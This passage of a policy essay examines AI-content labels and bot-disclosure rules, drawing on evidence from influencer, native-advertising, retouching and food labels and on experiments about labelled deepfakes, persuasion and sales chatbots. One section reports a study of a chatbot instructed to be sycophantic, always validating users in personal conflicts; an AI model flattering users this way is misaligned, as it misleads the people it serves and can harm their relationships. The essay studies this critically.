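| A bank's own bot that lets customers think it is human | Possibly the FTC or a state, if being human matters to customers | The only false belief |

A bot disclosure rule helps most in the last row, because nobody has to prove goodwill, a lost sale or a customer's reasons for caring. It does very little in the first row, where the bank's claim is the better remedy, at least against a scammer with assets.

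The Commission's guideline that AI agents must also disclose whom they act for partly covers both kinds of mistake. A scammer would lie about this. But if a legitimate company named the wrong principal, or gave a name confusingly close to a competitor's, the company itself would have made a misrepresentation that the competitor could use in a passing-off claim.

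## Did disclosure rules in other markets inform people?

A bot disclosure law, like any disclosure law, works only if somebody gives the notice and the person it is meant for sees it, understands it and acts on it. If 70% of cases got through each of these four steps, only 24% would get through all of them (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Studies of advertising, retouched photographs and food show where disclosures tend to fail.

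### Influencers who leave the label off

EU consumer law requires social media influencers to disclose when a brand has paid for a post, in money or in kind. In early 2024 the European Commission and the consumer authorities of 22 member states, Norway and Iceland published the results of a check of 576 influencers. According to the announcement on the website of ICPEN, an international network of consumer authorities, 97% of them posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed it.

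The 20% is a share of influencers, not of posts. An influencer who labelled nine advertisements out of ten would have counted as a failure, so followers may have seen labels on far more than a fifth of the advertisements. Still, many of the labels were poor. Only 34% of the influencers put the disclosure where followers could see it without clicking "read more" or scrolling. 38% didn't use the standard label that Instagram and other platforms offer, and some wrote "collaboration" or simply thanked the brand. The authorities marked 358 of the 576 influencers for further investigation.

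These influencers were easy to regulate because their accounts were public, most had large audiences, and officials could check their posts online. But each influencer decided whether to label each post, and had a commercial reason not to. An advertising agency that publishes a deepfake covered by Article 50 is in much the same position.

France has prescribed the wording of influencers' disclosures and raised the penalty for omitting them. *Ban-It-Harderism in European Consumer Law* explains that French influencers must label promotions "publicité" or "collaboration commerciale", and that those who don't can face two years in prison and a €300,000 fine. Norwegian law also generally requires influencers to label advertisements clearly, but in April the national consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2026), complained to the regulator about poor labelling on social media.

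### Labels that readers miss

Native advertisements are paid content in the style of the articles around them, so a label is often the only sign that somebody paid for them. In *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018) tested such labels on a representative sample of 800 American adults. Most participants read a 515-word article about mobile banking that was an advertisement for Bank of America, on a page from Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. The researchers varied the label's wording and prominence, and whether the bank's logo appeared beside it. They then asked participants whether the page had contained any advertising and, if so, where.

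Only 9% of those who saw the native advertisement recognised it as one.

| Version of the label | Readers who recognised the advertisement |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from" the bank | 12.0% |
| Small, pale grey text | 5.5% |
| Larger text on a red background | 11.0% |
| No logo | 6.6% |
| Bank's logo | 10.5% |

Plain wording more than tripled recognition, but 88% of the people who saw the plainest wording still missed the advertisement. Older and less educated readers were the most likely to miss it. The true recognition rates may be somewhat higher, because some readers may have taken "advertising" to mean only banners. But an earlier University of Georgia experiment with different labels got a similar result, with 17 of 242 subjects (7%) recognising the advertisement (Wang 2016, *Some official evidence that many readers can’t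 tell native ads from editorial*).

The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* reports an eye-tracking study in which 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Laws that require a notice at the start may therefore put it where many readers miss it. But by the time readers reach a label in the middle, they may have accepted half the article as journalism. Using both positions would probably be better than choosing one.

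People may look at a label without understanding it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (2020) pooled earlier studies and found that recognising sponsored content made people remember it better but did not change how they judged it. Their judgement changed when they understood what sponsorship meant. Testing only whether people remember a label can therefore make the label seem more useful than it is.

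On social media, people may also use a label to decide what to skip. *Blending in or standing out* (2025) tracked the eye movements of 152 Instagram users, mostly young adults, as they scrolled through a mock feed in which 8 of the 29 posts were advertisements. Those who looked at the "sponsored" label early often immediately lost interest in the rest of the post. Others said they had not noticed the label until late.

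Publishers know that a noticeable label can hurt their credibility. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, readers who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among those who missed it. Amazeen and Wojdynski also cite evidence that some publishers made their labels less prominent after advertisers complained. Margarine manufacturers had the same motive when they printed "butter" in large letters and "ine" in small ones.

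### What a retouching label tells the viewer

Israel in 2012, France in 2017 and Norway in 2021 passed laws requiring a label on advertisements in which a model's body is digitally altered. Legislators hoped the labels would stop viewers, especially girls and young women, from comparing themselves with bodies that don't exist. Israel's law also bans models with a body mass index below 18.5, according to *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression*.

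Norway's rule has applied since July 2022 and is unusually precise. Under the Norwegian Consumer Authority's guidance, a standard label must cover about 7% of the picture, contrast with the background and normally sit in the top left corner. In a film, it must stay on screen throughout. An advertiser needs the label after narrowing a waist, enlarging lips or removing a single pimple, but not after changing hair colour or using make-up and flattering light. If the authority suspects retouching, the advertiser must prove there was none, so the authority recommends keeping the original files.

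This is close to the list of operations that would suit AI labels better than a percentage. It also makes inspection easier, because the person who has the editing records bears the burden of proof. But a photograph with one pimple removed gets the same label as one with a remodelled body, so viewers can't tell from the label how much the picture differs from the person. Meta's "Made with AI" label had the same problem.

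*Altered Images* describes an experiment in which more than half of the participants did not notice that a photograph had been airbrushed. But telling viewers about the editing seems to do little good. In *Reducing the negative effects of media exposure on body image* (2016), a study of 1,268 women who looked at pictures of swimsuit models, disclaimers about Photoshop did not make the women more satisfied with their bodies.

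*This image has been digitally altered*, an article in The Conversation by a researcher in the field, reports that disclaimers on edited pictures don't make women judge them as less realistic or compare themselves with the models any less. In eye-tracking studies, labels could even draw more attention to the model's body. The researcher's explanation is that a picture sets a standard of beauty even for women who know it is fake, and that they can't correct for the editing because they never see the original.

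Some labels on altered photos of models did harm. York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women* summarises a review in which 11 studies found disclaimers ineffective. Labels that specified the alteration or carried a warning made women who were already very dissatisfied with their bodies feel worse. Women with restrictive eating habits ate less after seeing a model with a warning label than after seeing her without one.

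A more recent experiment had more encouraging results. In *Illegally beautiful*, Pfeuffer, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people sponsored posts by influencers, with or without a retouching disclosure. The disclosures lowered trust in the influencer and the brand. People with less trust were more critical of the post and compared their bodies less with the influencer's. But people who compare themselves less don't necessarily feel better, and the benefit depended on the disclosure making people distrust the advertiser, so few advertisers would disclose retouching voluntarily.

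Labels on unaltered pictures may work better than disclaimers on retouched ones. A 2026 review of 59 studies, announced by Babeș-Bolyai University, found limited or inconsistent effects from disclaimers but more favourable effects from "retouch-free" labels. These labels are marks of origin, which an honest advertiser might want to display. Some of the effect may come from the photographs themselves, since an unretouched photograph also tends to show a more ordinary body.

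It is also unclear how many Norwegians saw Norway's label in its first months. In *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged*, Zubi wrote in February 2023 that some brands had begun to use the label but that it was absent from influencers' feeds. Either influencers had stopped retouching their advertisements or they were hiding the retouching.

### Restaurant grades and trans fats

Los Angeles County requires restaurants to display a hygiene grade. *The Political Economy of Transparency* describes early research by Jin and Leslie (2003), which found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Hospital admissions can fall for other reasons, so the change in revenue is better evidence that diners acted on the grades.

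The grade has advantages over an influencer's label. An inspector assigns it, so the restaurant can't choose a flattering word. Customers see it at the door, when they can still eat elsewhere, and they know an A is better than a C. They also already want to avoid food poisoning, so they don't need to be persuaded to care.

Trans-fat labels show that a disclosure can work even if few shoppers read it. Trans fats form when manufacturers partly harden vegetable oil, as many margarine makers once did, and they raise the risk of heart disease. The United States has required food labels to list them since 2006. Center for Health Journalism's *Better Butter* (2015) explains that such a label can steer shoppers to another product or lead a manufacturer to remove the ingredient to avoid listing it. Scientific American's *How the Nutrition Facts Label Has Changed Food in the U.S.* offers a historian's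 judgement, rather than a measurement, that the wider nutrition label may have had its greatest effect in this second way.

Manufacturers can also ignore the rule. Brazil required trans-fat labels from 2003, but a 2009 study found that half of the country's margarine makers left the figures off. Argentina introduced a label in 2006, then passed a law in 2010 limiting trans fat to 2% of the total fat in vegetable oils and 5% in other foods. Once a government is confident that an ingredient is harmful, a limit protects people who never read labels.

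When disclosure leads to cleaner kitchens or healthier margarine, every customer benefits, including those who ignore the disclosure. Restaurant owners may clean up for everyone even if only a tenth of diners avoid dirty restaurants. A label on a deepfake mostly protects the people who notice it. If a tenth of viewers realise that a video is fake, the rest are still deceived unless somebody tells them. AI labels therefore need to inform a much larger share of people than restaurant grades do.

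It is also unclear whether companies should "reformulate" to avoid an AI label. Removing trans fat makes food healthier, but replacing an AI-made landscape with a stock photograph doesn't make an advertisement more honest. A company might also keep using AI but change its process to fall just outside the legal definition, as margarine manufacturers did by using naturally yellow oils.

### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

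The best-known critics of disclosure laws are the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. Their paper *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) identifies several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects from pawnshops to dog breeders. It also reviews studies of such rules and concludes that the rules generally don't work.

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) argues that mandatory disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In its account, disclosure rarely succeeds because legislators have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them properly, and people have to read, understand and use them, often while making an unfamiliar decision. Disclosures also pile up, and nobody has time for all of them. Requiring disclosure can even do harm, because a legislature may then feel that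 it has dealt with the problem and neglect a better remedy.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two scholars overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. Their main examples, such as loan terms, consent to surgery and the fine print of contracts, are hard ones. A borrower has to weigh interest, fees and penalties against one another, while someone who reads "This is a machine" has only a single fact to understand. The objection about disclosures piling up does apply to AI, however, and becomes stronger as more content carries a label.

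Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful, though they also think many disclosure policies fail. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), they analysed eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. They argue that successful policies give accurate information, keep ahead of companies' attempts to find loopholes and start from what ordinary people need.

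*Targeting Transparency* (2013), by the same three authors, describes successful disclosure as a cycle in which people have to notice the information and use it in their choices, and companies have to notice those choices and improve what they do. The cycle can also fail because of how companies respond. Hospitals that had to publish some measures of patient safety could neglect the unpublished ones or turn away high-risk patients. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for another tool when nobody agrees on what to measure, when a risk can't be explained clearly or when the agency in charge lacks the capacity to run the system.

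The two sides disagree mainly about whether the usual failure can be avoided. The evidence on native advertising favours the critics, since even the best label reached only about one reader in eight. The restaurant grades favour Fung, Graham and Weil, but few disclosures meet their conditions as fully. Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem right that legislators should not assume a disclosure will work, but they seem wrong if they mean that a short, well-placed one never can.

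### What a useful AI label would need

The person who gains from leaving a label off should not be the only one responsible for adding it. Restaurants post a grade that someone else decides, whereas influencers label their own posts. For AI content, the generator could add the label by default and the platform could display it, so a deployer would have to remove it deliberately rather than just forget to add it.

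AI labels should use the same plain words everywhere. "AI-generated video" should work better than "AI info", for the same reason that "paid advertisement" worked better than "partner content". The label should also appear where people are already looking, which for a video means inside the frame. Shoppers in *Jif* ignored the labels on plastic lemons because they had already learned what they wanted to know from the shape, and a realistic face may lead viewers to ignore a label in the same way.

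Viewers also need to know what AI changed. "AI altered this speaker's words" is much more useful than "edited with AI", and it wouldn't apply to a photographer who had only removed dust from a picture. If trivial edits needed no label, people would see fewer labels and might take more notice of them. More detail could go behind a click, as in the interactive version of the EU icon, provided the main fact is visible without one.

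People should be able to act on the information. A customer who learns that Emma is a machine can ask for a human, and California's AB 1609 requires large businesses to try to connect them to one. The best moment for the notice may be just before the customer reveals a medical condition or agrees to a payment. A notice at the start of the chat is easier to check, but the customer may have forgotten it by that point.

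Regulators should test labels on ordinary users before requiring them. They could put a labelled video in a realistic feed, let a few hundred people scroll past it, and ask them what they thought they had seen. Measuring the size of the letters is cheaper, but the red label for the bank's advertisement was large and most readers still didn't understand what it meant. Weil and colleagues warn that disclosure systems deteriorate unless governments keep revising them, so regulators would need to test labels more than once.

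Labels are the wrong remedy for some AI content, even if everybody understands them. Weil and colleagues give the example of mercury in food, where a ban is better than a warning that some people will miss. An AI-made intimate image humiliates the real person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake, so the EU had good reason to ban such images instead of requiring a label.

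## What do AI labels do to what people believe and do?

People can learn from an AI label how a picture was made, but not whether what it shows is true. Margarine labels rarely had this problem, because shoppers mainly needed to know whether the fat was margarine. Someone who sees an AI-made picture of a flood mostly wants to know whether the flood happened, and an honest newspaper might use such a picture to illustrate a real flood. David Rand, a management scientist who studies these labels, observes in an MIT Sloan article that much misleading content does not involve AI, and that much of what people make with AI misleads nobody.

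Researchers distinguish process labels, such as "AI-generated", from truth labels, such as "false" or "misleading". The policy paper *Labeling AI-Generated Content* argues that governments and platforms should decide what they want a label to achieve before they design it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a process label, though many of the article's supporters hope the label will also stop people from believing falsehoods. Most evidence on whether a process label can do this comes from experiments that show some people labelled content and others the same content without a label.

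### Belief in labelled content

In *From AI labels to trust*, an October 2026 study of AI-made videos, people who saw an AI label judged the videos less authentic than people who saw no label did. But the label had no direct effect on whether they trusted the videos or intended to share them.

*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, tested how labels affect whether people believe what pictures show. The 877 participants, all German Instagram users, saw twelve posts, six with news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures had a label, either "AI-generated" or "misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened.

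Both labels lowered belief in the pictures by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. That is just under 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 39th. The wording of the label made no detectable difference, so these viewers apparently treated "AI-generated" as a general warning. They were well educated and 31 years old on average, and older Instagram users might respond differently.

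Wording mattered more in two American experiments from late 2023. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 people one post with an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), and the label "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 SD. In the second, a label that described the picture as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

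The label "AI-generated" alone had no detectable effect in either experiment on whether people would share or like the post. In the first experiment, "manipulated" and "false" made people less willing to share or like it. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a fake may therefore need a label that tells people whether the post is true. Such a label is much harder to supply, because a fact-checker has to find out what happened, while software can read a watermark almost instantly.

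The label in these experiments was a small banner under the picture, and some participants said they missed it at first. All the posts were misleading, so the results can't show whether labels made people more accurate or only more suspicious.

To tell whether labels reduce belief in false claims specifically or in labelled posts generally, researchers have to include true posts. Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, showed 1,354 Americans and Europeans 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a real photograph or an AI-made picture. Labels on the AI-made pictures reduced belief in the false claims, as intended, but also in the true ones. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026), a summary from the research institute behind the study, reports that labels left participants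 less able overall to tell true claims from false.

The researchers had asked participants to look for false claims, which would make anyone more suspicious than usual. They also couldn't find enough true posts with AI-made pictures, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. But *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a larger pair of experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labels on AI-made pictures lowered belief in political news posts even when the posts were true.

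The same thing happens with text. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false. This suggests that a label stating what the AI did would be fairer to a reporter who had used it only for a headline. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) repeated the basic result with a nationally representative sample of British adults but found few wider effects.

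### Do unlabelled pictures seem more real?

The free-speech group FIRE predicted that unlabelled fakes would look more genuine once people expected AI content to carry a label. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by leaving half of their AI pictures unlabelled. People who had seen labels on some pictures rated the unlabelled ones 1.9 points more authentic on a 100-point scale than people who had seen no labels did.

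Part of that increase was an improvement, because belief in real photographs rose by 2.4 points. Belief in the unlabelled AI pictures rose by 1.1 points, which was too little to rule out chance. The experiment supports the idea that people take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real, but it is weak evidence that labels make people more likely to believe unlabelled fakes.

Even if belief in unlabelled fakes rose by the full 1.9 points, labels would reduce belief in fakes overall as long as platforms labelled more than about 17% of them. At that rate, the 9-point fall for labelled fakes would offset the rise for unlabelled ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes in their sample of public posts, which would give an average fall of almost 2 points. But this calculation treats every fake as equally harmful, and the unlabelled ones may well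 be the worst.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when other posts carried labels, people became more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs. Better coverage would not fix this, because a real photograph of an old flood with a caption that places it in the wrong city would correctly carry no AI label. Explaining the system to viewers may not help much either. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on fact-checking labels in which unlabelled items gained credibility even after participants had read how the labelling worked.

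People may react differently once labels are routine. The German participants answered in April 2025, sixteen months before the EU's labelling duties applied, and each participant in Wittenberg and colleagues' study saw a single unfamiliar label. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that labels lose some of their force with repetition. China, where labels have been compulsory since September 2025, would be a good place to test this. Its regulator publishes counts of penalties and removals, which don't measure what viewers believed, but platforms there could compare how often people share labelled posts and similar AI-generated posts that went unlabelled.

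### Deepfakes that people know are fake

Many viewers still rely on a deepfaked confession when they know from a label that it is fake, even though they have no reason to.

The two largest and most recent tests, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), each involved 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician driving the car. Before the video, some saw a warning for at least five seconds that it had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was probably false. This warning combined a process label with a truth label and was much harder to miss than an icon in a corner.

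The warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt. It accounted for about 13% of the variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment, after allowing for the other factor the researchers varied, and 6% in the second. But people who had seen the warning still thought him guiltier than people who had never watched the video did. Some participants in the second experiment also heard that the witness had fraud convictions, but this and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect.

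Spearing and colleagues suggest that people want a complete story. The warning did not tell them who else could have driven the car. If so, a correction naming the real driver might work better than a label, but platforms can rarely provide one.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) used confessions instead of accusations. In their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in Britain, a fictional vegan influencer admitted eating meat. A specific warning identified the video as a deepfake, while a generic one only mentioned that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share of viewers in the second and third experiments who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

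| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 87% | 63% | 47% |
| Official, real recording | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 88% | not tested | 56% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83% | not tested | 79% |

In the second experiment, the specific warning cut the share of people who relied on the fake confession by almost half. But across the three experiments, 64 of the 129 people who believed a warning and knew the video was fake still used it to reach a verdict. In a comparison group that watched a version with noise covering the incriminating words, only 10% thought the official was guilty.

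The generic warning made people less sure that the person in the video was guilty, but no more likely to think the video was a deepfake. It had the same effect on the real recording, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings. A specific warning falsely attached to the real recording also made people less sure of the official's guilt, so a politician could benefit from a forged watermark.

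The main weakness of these experiments is that the official and the influencer were fictional. Participants knew nothing else about them and may have accepted the confession as part of a story. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people behind each percentage in the table. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that found a similar effect on support for political candidates, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. This makes the fictional setting less likely to be the whole explanation.

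### Labels and persuasion

A picture works as evidence because people assume a camera recorded it, so they lose their reason to believe it when they learn that AI made it. An argument doesn't depend on its author in the same way, because good reasons to pay student athletes are just as good when a machine has written them.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as payments to student athletes or imports of cheaper drugs. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about its author.

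The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way, so the label removed at most a little under a fifth of the persuasive effect. It also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 95% believed it, so these results can't be explained by people overlooking it. Older people were somewhat less persuaded by a message with an AI label than by one with a human label.

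The label described the AI as an expert trained in American policy, a more flattering description than the "AI-generated" on most content. The researchers also corrected factual errors by hand and chose subjects on which few people had firm views. A plain label on a misleading message about abortion might have a different effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one. In another, disclosure hardly mattered if the message suited the reader's personality.

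A label can be useful even if it leaves a message just as persuasive. Some shoppers who read "oleomargarine" on the tub bought it anyway because they wanted a cheap fat, but they knew from the label what they were buying. Legislators can't, however, rely on a process label to weaken AI-written propaganda. These results suggest that an influence campaign could honestly label thousands of messages and the messages would keep most of their effect.

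### Customers and companions

The strongest and oldest evidence that bot disclosure changes behaviour comes from *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*. In that study, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. They were customers of a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Bots that did not identify themselves sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When bots identified themselves before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%.

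Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and ended calls sooner. They thought it less knowledgeable and less sympathetic, although it used the same sales routine. This experiment recorded real purchases, whereas most later studies recorded only what people said they would do. It doesn't show whether knowing left customers better off, because some may have avoided a product they didn't need and others may have missed a useful one.

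Disclosing later reduced sales less, but Article 50 requires disclosure by the first interaction, so a company in the EU can't lawfully wait until the customer is interested. Sales also fell less among customers with experience of AI. Far more people now have such experience, so the effect has probably shrunk since 2019.

In the newest chatbot experiment, AI disclosure had no measurable effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to be sycophantic, meaning that it always treated the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label. A second group saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with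 them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's banner added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

The plain disclosure had no detectable effect on trust, whether people thought they were in the right, or whether they would try to repair the relationship. The stronger warnings lowered trust by between 0.1 and 0.2 SD and made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again. But they did not reliably make people more willing to apologise or less sure of being right. Ibrahim and colleagues could not rule out a small benefit of up to about 0.2 SD on how right people felt.

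The two results are compatible. A customer who answers the phone expects a person, so the disclosure corrects a false belief. Ibrahim's participants had come to chat with an AI system and probably knew it, so the banners gave them no new information. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the flattery still worked because it made participants feel understood, and none of the banners detectably reduced that feeling.

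New York requires companion apps to remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and California requires such reminders for minors. A permanent banner is a more constant reminder than either law requires, but it had no measurable effect. A pop-up that interrupts the chat and suggests a break might do more, because users have to stop and deal with it. The conversations also lasted only eight exchanges, whereas a companion user may have been talking to the same character for months. But if such a user already knows that the companion is a machine, repeating the fact is unlikely to weaken the attachment. In that case the harm comes from how the companion behaves, and Ibrahim and colleagues accordingly recommend changing that behaviour.

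Disclosure can also make a helpful conversation less effective. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, especially among those who thought they were talking to a human. Gallegos and colleagues cite other conversational research that found no significant difference between labels, so the size of this effect is uncertain. It is a weak reason to let health services lie to people about whether they are talking to an AI.

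### What disclosure costs the honest

Readers ask for more detail about AI in the news but may trust publishers less for providing it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which detailed disclosures led people to check sources more often but reduced their trust and willingness to subscribe, even though they had said they preferred detail. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) calls this a trade-off and finds that not every disclosure of AI use lowers trust. The stated reason for using AI can also matter. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed*, people responded better to AI-made news pictures when the publisher said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money.

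The broadest evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in settings that included teaching, advertising and design. People consistently trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, disclosure reduced students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading by 16%, investors' trust in a firm that used it in advertisements by 18%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20%. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted in the same way.

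Some of this distrust may be reasonable. A student who expected a professor to read her essay learns something relevant when she is told that software graded it. But people also rate identical work lower when it carries an AI label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 participants liked the same paintings less, and found them less beautiful, when the label named AI as the artist.

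The loss of trust seems to depend on whether people think they are seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. The EEG and eye-tracking paper describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. People trusted a supposedly AI-written profile less only if they believed that some of the profiles were written by humans and others by AI. Most real markets are mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that readers on Amazon voice suspicions about AI authorship in reviews of unlabelled books, so authors who wrote every word themselves can lose trust too.

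For somebody who does use AI, disclosure has a certain cost and silence a risky one. A second article from the University of Arizona, by the same researchers, reports that people lose even more trust when somebody else exposes their use of AI than when they admit it. A person who cares only about trust will therefore stay silent if

*chance of exposure × trust lost through exposure < trust lost through disclosure*

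Suppose the graphic designer would lose 20% of her clients' trust by disclosing and 40% if they found out later. The 40% is an assumption, but on those figures she does better by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below half. The chance may be far lower if she removes the metadata and her clients have no reliable detector. A company that makes sales calls has a similar incentive. If an undisclosed bot would sell to 100 customers in 1,000 and disclosure reduced sales by 80%, the company would make 20 sales. At a profit of $100 per sale, disclosure would cost it $8,000 for every thousand calls.

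A voluntary rule therefore tends to lose the people who were willing to follow it, because some of them stop disclosing when they see competitors keep quiet and win the work. A grocer who sold margarine honestly faced the same problem when the shop next door sold it as butter.

A legal duty to disclose doesn't remove the trust penalty, since Schilke and Reimann found it under both voluntary and mandatory disclosure. It can only make silence riskier, by adding a possible fine to what the designer loses if she is exposed. Automatic labels would help more, because the designer would no longer have to choose between protecting her reputation and telling the truth, and competitors who use the same generator would lose as much trust as she does.
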